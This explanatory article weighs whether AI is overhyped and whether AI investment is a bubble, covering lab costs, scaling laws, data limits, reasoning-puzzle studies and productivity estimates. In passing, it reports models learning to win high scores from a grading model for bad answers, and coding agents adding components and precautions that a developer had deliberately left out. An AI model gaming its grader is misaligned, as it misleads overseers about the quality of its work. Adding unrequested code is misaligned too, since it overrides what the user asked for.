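# Is AI overhyped, and is AI investment a bubble? The arguments and the evidence

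## What the dispute is about

Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, critics of the AI boom have made two claims, often together. The first is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Critics say these models are close to the limits of what they can do, and that the companies selling them promise more than they can deliver. The second claim is that companies and investors are putting more money into AI than they will ever get back, and that shares in AI companies are overpriced. "AI is overhyped" usually means the first claim and "AI is a bubble" the second, though many people use the two phrases interchangeably.

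Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and the chips inside them. Many professional investors think this is too much, a view they can hold while still thinking the models are superb. Stringham's *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026) cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which the share of fund managers who said companies were overinvesting in AI exceeded the share who said the opposite by a record 38 percentage points.

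### Two claims, four positions

Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that a technology can change the economy and still attract too much capital while people are building it. The internet did both in the late 1990s. Conversely, models could stop improving tomorrow and still earn back their cost if enough people pay for what they already do. Whether AI is overhyped and whether AI investment is a bubble are therefore separate questions, and each of the four combinations of answers has supporters.

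Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is optimistic about both AI and the investment in it. At a Financial Times summit in November 2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that most of the fiber-optic cable laid in the dot-com years went unused, whereas almost every AI chip was in use. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spoke at the same summit, did not believe that language models would reach human-level intelligence, but he saw so many uses for existing technology that "the investment is not wasted".

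A month earlier, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, had said that AI is real and would pay off in total, as cars and televisions did, but that most people involved in those industries did not do well. George Noble, a former manager at the investment firm Fidelity, expects both the technology and the investment to disappoint. He has argued that making models twice as good will take five times the energy and money.

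| | Investment repaid | Much of the investment not repaid |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress fast** | Jensen Huang | Jamie Dimon |
| **Progress slow** | Yann LeCun (2025) | George Noble |

Dimon fits his corner only loosely, since he was talking about who collects the gains, not the pace of research. LeCun has not stayed in his. Speaking at Brown University (2026), he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS". That is harsher than his remarks in London but doesn't quite contradict them, since he had said there too that AI was a bubble in this one sense. In his view, investors betting on useful assistants may get their money back, but those betting on human-level machines won't. Huang and LeCun also have a financial stake in the dispute, since Huang sells the chips and LeCun's new company, AMI Labs,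 has raised over $1 billion to pursue a rival approach.

### How a lab trains a model and runs it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and a frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains such models. A model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Before training, these numbers are more or less random, and the model produces gibberish.

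Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, fixes that. The lab feeds the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next word. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that word more likely. The lab repeats this over a vast amount of text. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, said at the London summit that he had built a tiny model of this kind in 1984, and that it learned features capturing the meaning of words just from guessing the next one. He said the idea took forty years to succeed because researchers lacked the computing power and the data. The industry's faith in scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters, comes from that experience.

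Later stages of training use rewards. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the lab strengthens whatever led to success. This is how labs turn a text predictor into an agent, a system that carries out a sequence of steps toward a goal.

Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Once ordinary software is written, another copy costs almost nothing, but a model has to compute each answer when it is requested, one token (a piece of the answer) at a time, because nobody can know in advance what users will ask. Every answer takes time on an expensive chip, and an agent that works for an hour uses a lot of it. Labs therefore pay for inference whenever customers use the model, in addition to paying for training before they have anything to sell.

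### One dollar, from customer to chipmaker

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, therefore spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. Salaries, sales and everything else took roughly another 45 cents, including about 12 cents for a non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The company therefore lost about three cents per dollar of revenue.

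Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has fallen sharply relative to its revenue. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.334 billion against revenue of $1.163 billion, or about two dollars for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion against revenue of $16.286 billion, or about 55 cents for each dollar, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). These ratios include computing for both serving customers and developing new models, so they don't show what it costs to serve a customer.

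Much of the 58 cents goes to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which own data centers and rent out computing power. *The finances of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. Hyperscalers do take a profit, but if they took none, about 35 of the 58 cents would cover servers, 6 would cover electricity, maintenance, staff and other operating costs, and 17 would cover networking, the building and its grid connection.

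Most of the 35 cents for servers goes to the chipmaker, which is Nvidia in Epoch AI's example. Nvidia pays some of that to the companies that manufacture its chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives an estimate from analysts at the broker Bernstein that chip factories get only 2.5 to 3 percent of the capital cost of a data center that uses Nvidia's GB200 chips.

In practice, the payments are more complicated. Some labs lease equipment more directly, Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI judges that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier labs at all. The order of payment still matters, because Nvidia books its revenue when it delivers the servers, while the hyperscaler collects rent over years, and that rent depends on whether customers keep paying the lab. Record profits at Nvidia are therefore good evidence that hyperscalers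 are spending, but much weaker evidence that anyone further down the chain will earn the money back.

### Why the spending comes first

The hyperscaler spends the $38 billion before any customer uses the computing capacity, and recovers it gradually. To compare this spending with yearly revenue, Epoch AI converts it into a yearly cost, based on how long the equipment lasts and the return that investors require. By this calculation, every $100 of servers has to bring in about $24 a year. The whole gigawatt costs roughly $8.5 billion a year, including operations. A lab that spends 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing would need nearly $15 billion a year in sales to cover that cost, again with no profit for the owner. The yearly cost is uncertain, rising to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

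The labs also commit to spending years in advance. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had signed computing and infrastructure agreements worth about $895.4 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It owes $447.5 billion of that before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. But most of its customers pay for what they use, and Anthropic warned investors that long-term contracts do not cover much of its revenue. Rubio-Licht (2026) points out this mismatch between spending commitments and revenue in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

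Companies sign such contracts because waiting is expensive too. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year deals, and that it blamed such purchases for most of its third-quarter operating loss. A lab that orders too little pays the higher price or turns customers away, while one that orders too much has to pay for chips it can't use. Labs therefore have to guess demand several years ahead, in a business whose revenue has recently multiplied every year.

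Across the industry, spending looks far ahead of revenue. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) of $105 billion in August 2026. The four big spenders' capital expenditure for the year is about seven times that. The comparison is crude, because the spending buys assets that will serve many customers for several years, while the run rate covers only two companies at one moment. Still, it shows how much of the case for the spending depends on income that does not exist yet.

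### What a bubble is

In everyday talk a bubble is any price that has gone up fast and looks silly. Economists mean something narrower. Wang and Chen split the price of an asset into two parts:

*price = fundamental value + bubble component*

An asset's fundamental value is the income it is expected to produce, discounted to today. Discounting means counting a dollar next year as less than a dollar now, because of the wait and the risk. The bubble component is whatever people pay above fundamental value because they expect to sell the asset for more. The economist Joseph Stiglitz gave the usual definition, which is that a bubble exists if a price is high today only because investors think it will be higher tomorrow.

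A bubble in this sense has to keep growing. Suppose investors require a return of 8 percent a year, and $10 of a share's price is bubble. That $10 produces no income, so it is worth holding only if buyers expect it to be worth $10.80 in a year. If they also see a one-in-ten chance that it will vanish in the meantime, it has to reach $12 if it survives, a rise of 20 percent. A price that includes a bubble can therefore fall just because it has stopped rising. It also means that people can reasonably buy into something they know is a bubble.

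On this definition, investors can lose money without there being a bubble. An investor who pays a high price because she expects high income, and is wrong, has made a bad forecast. So has a hyperscaler that builds a data center to run rather than resell, if the income falls short. Much of the argument about AI is about bad forecasts of this kind, although people call them a bubble. Bubbles and bad forecasts also reinforce each other, since a company with an expensive share price can raise money for construction cheaply.

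### Why fundamental value is hard to pin down

To find the bubble component one has to subtract fundamental value from the price, and fundamental value depends on the future. The simplest case is an asset whose income grows at the same rate forever. Discount each year's income and add up the endless series, and the sum collapses to a short formula:

*value = income / (discount rate − growth rate)*

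The formula uses next year's income and works only if the growth rate is below the discount rate. Suppose an asset will earn $1 next year and the discount rate is 8 percent. If the income grows at 3 percent a year, the asset is worth 1 / (0.08 − 0.03), or $20. If it grows at 5 percent, the asset is worth 1 / (0.08 − 0.05), or about $33, which is two thirds more. At a price of $33, someone who expects 5 percent growth sees a fair price, while someone who expects 3 percent sees a bubble of about $13.

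Waiting for evidence helps less than one might hope, because nearly all of the $13 gap between the two cases comes from income after year ten. The first ten years of income are worth about $7.60 today in the slow case and $8.20 in the fast one. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast for the coming decade and still disagree about whether the price is absurd.

The problem is worse for AI companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, and a formula that assumes a constant growth rate can't be used with growth that fast. Analysts instead forecast income for some years, then assume that growth settles down and estimate a single value for all later income. Anthropic told investors that it did not expect comparable growth to continue and could not assure them of any growth. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook,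 valued the company at $1.42 trillion, or at $1.27 trillion if its spending on AI resources passed $600 billion before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up. Buyers on its first day of trading valued it at about $1.76 trillion.

A deeper difficulty, which Wang and Chen take from the economist Eugene Fama, is that any test of whether a price is too high also tests the model used to calculate the "right" price. If the two prices differ, either the market or the model is wrong, and the test can't show which. Wang and Chen therefore combine several kinds of evidence and assess chips, cloud computing, data centers, AI models and applications separately. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some of its parts.

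### The main dates

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2025, the Stargate data-center project was announced, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and AI shares fell sharply. Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion in July 2025 and passed $5 trillion in October. The Bank of England warned about AI valuations that month. South Korea's stock market crashed in June and July 2026. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and listed its shares on November 19. The S&P 500 index of large US companies also entered a correction (a fall of at least 10 percent from its recent high) in November. Warning signs appeared in the bond market in December 2026.

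## The case that language models are near their limits

Sceptics about the technology seldom deny that language models improved enormously between 2019 and 2024, but they argue that the method behind those gains is becoming less effective. Each increase in model size and training text, they say, costs more and produces a smaller improvement. They add that the supply of text is finite and that the models still make mistakes no careful person would make. Several researchers who helped build the technology share some of these doubts, which accounts for much of the case's credibility.

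### Each gain costs far more than the last

The argument starts from a measurement that made the labs optimistic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each one. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text. For every token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a very smooth curve as computing power grows, as long as the model and its training data grow too:

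*loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05)*

The exponent is so small that ten times the computing power cuts the loss by only about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power (2^20, because 1/0.05 = 20).

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, thinks the industry has been too impressed by this result. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he points out that a millionfold rise in computing power only halves the loss. The usual graph makes this look like rapid progress because both axes are logarithmic. If accuracy means 1 divided by the loss, the computing power needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord notes that computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they regard as tractable.

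Labs also find better ways to train. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that computing power for training was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to a third each year. Together they amount to a twelvefold yearly increase in effective computing power. He answers that better algorithms only lower the starting requirement and leave the exponent unchanged. That is true, but they still shorten the time needed for a millionfold increase from ten years at fourfold growth to about five and a half at twelvefold growth.

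There is a further problem for the optimists. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no amount of computing will bring the loss to zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore gives the law with a floor:

*loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)*

Here A and α are numbers that researchers fit to their own experiments. If the floor is high enough, no amount of spending can halve the total loss. The textbook also warns that the law describes results within the range of the experiments behind it and is not guaranteed to hold outside that range. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curve, but they too expected one eventually.

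The best reply is that customers pay for what a model can do, and a small cut in loss can come with a large gain in ability. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again. If Kaplan's formula held that far, each step cut the loss by only 19 percent, and the two together by about 35 percent. Yet GPT-2 tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, and GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam. Part of the explanation is that loss is a logarithm. Halving it from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token about twentyfold, from about 0.25 percent to 5 percent.

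Ord accepts this reply in principle. He writes that the real-world value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures, and that a rich enough company might reach something extremely valuable before its money runs out. So the disagreement is about how loss relates to usefulness, which the scaling law does not measure.

He thought in January 2025 that progress per dollar was probably getting worse on most measures. One can check whether that continued. If it did, each visible improvement since then should have needed a far larger budget than the one before, and no lab should have been able to make a much better model for the same money.

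### There is only one internet

Bigger models also need more text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when the supply would run short, and they revised their forecast in 2024. They estimated that the indexed web (the pages a search engine can find) held about 510 trillion tokens of text, though the true number could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Because much of it is junk, they judged that a lab could use only 10 to 40 percent of it without hurting the model. But a lab can train a model on the same text several times, which they counted as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. After both adjustments, the usable stock came to roughly 400 trillion tokens.

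The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, which is why the forecast centers on 2028, with a full range of 2026 to 2032. The date would be slightly earlier if labs keep training small models on more text than is efficient for training, as they often do to make them cheaper to run.

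The size of the web is very uncertain, but demand is growing 2.4-fold a year, so a stock four times as large would last only about 19 months longer. Images and video would also add only about 19 months, if labs could use the same share of them as of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the images and video on the web are equivalent to 1,650 trillion tokens.

Ilya Sutskever took up the argument in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. His talk drew attention because he co-founded OpenAI and was one of the most influential believers in scaling. He wrote on one of his slides that "pre-training as we know it will end". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*, he compared data to fossil fuel because computing power keeps growing and the internet does not. He did not think progress would stop at once, and in press coverage that Low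 (2024) reposted, he said existing data could still take AI further.

A lab that has used up the available text can have models write more. But a model trained on its own output, or that of a similar model, may pick up the errors and lose the variety of human writing, a problem researchers call model collapse. The danger is much smaller where the lab can check the output automatically, for example by running generated code or verifying a mathematical answer, and throw away whatever fails.

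Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, works on the same principle and needs no human text for each solution. But it teaches a model little for the computing power it uses. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained why in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at a math problem and three reach the right answer. Training then strengthens every step in those three attempts, including wrong turns that didn't affect the result. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt is scored only once, at the end. When a task has no checkable answer, labs can use a second model to score the attempts, but he said that the model in training soon learns to get high scores for bad answers.

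The finite stock of text is a good argument that developers can't keep training models on ever more human writing, but a weaker argument that progress must stop. Villalobos and colleagues, who forecast the shortage, list generated data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient training as ways to continue. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a shortage of data would stall scaling at 10 percent. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues is easy to check. If the trend of the early 2020s holds, the largest training sets will be about as big as the whole usable stock of text by 2028, or by 2032 at the latest.

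### Brilliant on one problem, lost on the next

Another complaint is that language models don't really learn general rules, a problem that more text or computing power may not fix. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the field's best-known critic, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and badly on cases that differ from them. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he wrote that scaling would not solve this. He wants researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which handle explicit rules and variables the way an ordinary computer program does.

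The most famous experiment on this question came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers distrusted the usual math tests because people had scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower. This suggested that the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data. To avoid some of that problem, the researchers used puzzles, which they could make gradually harder and whose every move a program could check.

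One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Each model had 25 attempts at each stack size.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds solved almost none, and on the Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they were well within their output limit. Giving a model the algorithm, so that it only had to carry out the steps, hardly helped.

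Success also depended little on the length of the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move puzzle called River Crossing. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the model failed because larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, which is close to what Marcus would expect.

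Critics soon found a serious mistake. The Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. He also argued that models cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the lists of moves were so long. When he asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

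His point about length is weaker than his point about the boat. He calculated that the models had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, but most of them failed before nine. Writing a well-known program is also a different skill from carrying out its steps. In a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers, and reported that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space.

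Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out answer length as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still failed at around eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of pairs was therefore the wrong measure of difficulty for that puzzle, and much of Apple's most dramatic result disappeared once unsolvable puzzles were excluded.

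The reasoning models of mid-2025 could not reliably carry out a long mechanical procedure without running a program, which is a narrower finding than the headlines of June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, many of whom would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. They barred the models from running programs, arguing that a math teacher sets an exam to see the student's reasoning, not to learn the answer. That is a fair way to study reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about a product, because a customer who needs 1,023 correct moves can let the model write a program.

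#### Small errors over many steps

There is also a purely arithmetical reason to expect trouble with long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, then over *n* steps

*chance of success = p^n*

LeCun has argued since 2023 that errors build up in models that produce one token after another, since any token can take the output off course. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is 37 percent, and through 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 percent.

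Ord found a similar pattern in agents. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), he showed that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person could explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. If the risk is constant, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 80 percent of 19-minute tasks, and it would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less.

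The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Programmers make many mistakes and still produce working software because they test it. If an agent catches and repairs nine of every ten of its errors, its effective accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. The formula also supports the optimists' case, because an improvement that would barely show on a short test can make the feasible task ten times as long. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it has an even chance of completing 693.

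Apple's own results don't fit the simple formula either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten. If every move carried the same risk of error, the number of disks would not affect when the first error came. Something about the larger puzzle made the model more error-prone from early on, which is more a problem of generalization than of accumulated slips.

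At the end of 2024, Marcus made a testable forecast about AI's reliability. He bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 AI would not be able to do as many as eight of the ten tasks on an agreed list. The tasks include writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

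### Doubts from people who built it

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Many users found it only somewhat better than what they already had. Some preferred the previous model, so OpenAI brought that model back for paying customers within days. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

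GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, though. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. The disappointment with GPT-5 therefore doesn't show what a much larger training run would have achieved. OpenAI may have seen better uses for its computers at that point than more pretraining, which is roughly what Sutskever had predicted.

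That autumn the doubters included people who understood the technology well. Fortune (2025) reported Karpathy's interview with Patel as a sobering verdict on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Karpathy said an agent that could work like an employee or an intern was about a decade away, around 2035. He said of the industry's claims, "It's slop", and wondered whether companies were exaggerating to raise money.

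His evidence was his recent experience writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from start to finish. Coding agents had been little use. They kept trying to put in a standard component that he had deliberately left out, and they cluttered his code with precautions he didn't need. He concluded that models are bad at code nobody has written before. But he also called the models amazing and the remaining problems tractable, and he admitted that his estimate of a decade was mostly a feeling based on about 15 years in the field.

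In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that he had gone from writing about 80 percent of his code himself, with autocomplete, in November to leaving about 80 percent to agents in December. The change came sooner than he might have expected, and it greatly weakens the nanochat example. It doesn't refute his forecast for 2035, since a good coding agent is not yet the equivalent of an employee.

Sutskever gave his fullest account in November 2025, also to Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". His main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while another practices for 100 hours, does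 nearly as well and has the better career. He suspected that labs make this worse by designing their training tasks with the public tests in mind, so models do very well on hard exams but reintroduce one bug when fixing another.

Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Headlines had made his view sound like a prediction of a standstill. He had also told Patel that companies could earn "stupendous revenue" with current methods, though perhaps not profits. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to look for what is missing, so he has an interest in others not having found it.

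Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. A forecast that wide is hard to prove wrong, but Ord would probably defend its width. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when AI will start to transform the world, and that there isn't enough evidence for anyone to feel sure.

LeCun takes the firmest position of the three insiders. He believes that a system trained on text lacks a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that no amount of scaling will supply them. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years, so by 2030 at the latest, nobody in their right mind would use the current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. His remarks at Brown University in 2026 suggest that his view has not softened.

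Such views appear to be common among researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed them for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), which a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on from summer 2024 to spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). According to The Decoder, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Sixty percent thought that at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is roughly Marcus's position.

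Sceptics often cite the 76 percent figure, and sometimes infer more from it than it supports. Van der Weij noted that 67 percent of the 475 respondents worked in universities and 19 percent in companies. Most therefore did not work at the labs with the largest models, so they knew less about unreleased systems but also had less reason to promote them. The question was also about AGI, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect the same methods, with a few additions, to take over a good deal of paid work.

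## The case that economic gains will be small or slow

A second group of sceptics, mostly economists and people who study how technologies spread, accepts that the models keep improving but doubts that this will change the economy much, at least within a decade. Some expect small gains because they think AI will cut costs in only a few percent of all the work people do. Others expect enormous gains that take decades to arrive. Either outcome could hurt investors who need their money back by 2030.

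### Two-thirds of a percent in ten years

In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. The consultancy McKinsey's highest estimate was 3.4 percentage points of economic growth a year, including the effect of other kinds of automation. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, used a simple calculation to check such forecasts. It estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.064 percentage points a year.

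His measure is total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. To estimate it he uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result that links savings in one part of an economy to productivity in the whole. If trucking makes up 5 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.5 percent. For AI the rule becomes:

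*productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving*

To estimate how much of the economy AI would affect, Acemoglu began with a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge how much of each of 19,265 work tasks AI could do. He counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of it, weighted occupations by their wages, and got 20 percent of the economy. But firms will use AI only where it is profitable. The best estimate he could find of how often that would be true was for computer vision, where Svanberg and colleagues thought automation would be worthwhile for 23 percent of the exposed tasks. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6 percent of the economy.

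The cost saving comes from two experiments. People with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant worked about 14 percent faster. The average of the two is 27 percent, but labor makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of such work, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent.

*(0.20 × 0.23) × (0.27 × 0.535) = 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066*

The April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave a figure of 0.71 percent. Using a labor share of 57 percent instead of 53.5 percent is enough to produce that figure.

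Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because some of the exposed work is harder for AI. Writing a press release has a clear goal and plenty of examples to learn from, while diagnosing a patient depends on context and often has no obvious measure of success. He classed about 27 percent of the exposed work as hard and assumed that AI would save 7 percent of the labor cost of that work, a guess set at half the saving in the customer service experiment. That lowers the total to 0.53 percent.

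Acemoglu's figures imply a US economy of roughly $28 trillion, so a saving of 0.66 percent would be worth about $185 billion a year by the end of the decade. American firms would not knowingly pay more than that for tools whose only benefit was the saving. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan four times as much capital expenditure in 2026 alone. The comparison leaves out foreign customers, consumers and advertising, so it doesn't prove that the spending is too high. But if Acemoglu is right, savings on existing office work in the US can't pay for it.

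### Same formula, ten times the gain

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. Its central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, or 6.8 percent over the decade. The last column below shows the results of changing one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time and keeping the others fixed.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
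|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | 0.66% gain | 6.8% gain | |

The projected gain depends mainly on how much of the economy AI affects. Even if AI did the labor in Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks at no cost, the gain would be only about 2.5 percent over ten years. The gain would reach the Goldman Sachs forecast only if firms found AI worth using across far more of the economy.

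Exposure makes the biggest difference between the two sides' estimates, and their exposure figures are also the hardest to compare. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks people do, and they assume that the share of GDP would be similar. Acemoglu's 20 percent leaves out a task entirely if AI could do 40 percent of the work. The first figure is therefore probably too high and the second too low.

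Aghion and Bunel make the stronger argument about where AI is profitable to use. Svanberg and colleagues calculated their 23 percent at the prices of the time, so applying it to a whole decade means assuming that AI won't get cheaper. If computing costs fall 22 percent a year, the share rises to about 50 percent within ten years, and if they halve every year, it reaches about 80 percent. Acemoglu objected that chips are only part of the cost, since firms also need programmers and data. When he assumed that costs would fall 10 percent a year, which he called "quite aggressive", his estimated gain rose only to about 0.9 percent.

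The savings figures are dated too, because they describe early assistants that helped a person with part of a task. An agent that finished the whole task could save much more. Aghion and Bunel also point out that the customer service staff's gains grew with practice, from 14 percent in the first month to about 25 percent after three months.

Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with every input at its lowest plausible value and 1.24 with every input at its highest. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8 points within the same framework, using records of what people do with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate, but the range is wide even without Anthropic's figures. The formula shows which assumptions lead to a large gain, but it can't establish whether they are true.

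### New products and faster research

Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity and estimates the gains from two of them, automating tasks and helping people with tasks they still do. He sets aside improvements to work that machines already do, and gives no productivity estimate for new kinds of work. He also leaves out faster science, because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years.

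*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this the paper's main failing. Doing existing tasks more cheaply raises output once, after which growth returns to normal, whereas faster research can raise growth year after year. The essay argues that even a modest shift toward computing-heavy research could double productivity growth. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts US productivity growth since 1947 at about 2 percent a year, so doubling it would add about thirty times Acemoglu's annual figure.

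Jones and Tonetti, who study the history of automation, give a reason to worry about the other omission. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve much faster than people do. A method that counts the saving at one moment will miss most of that later gain.

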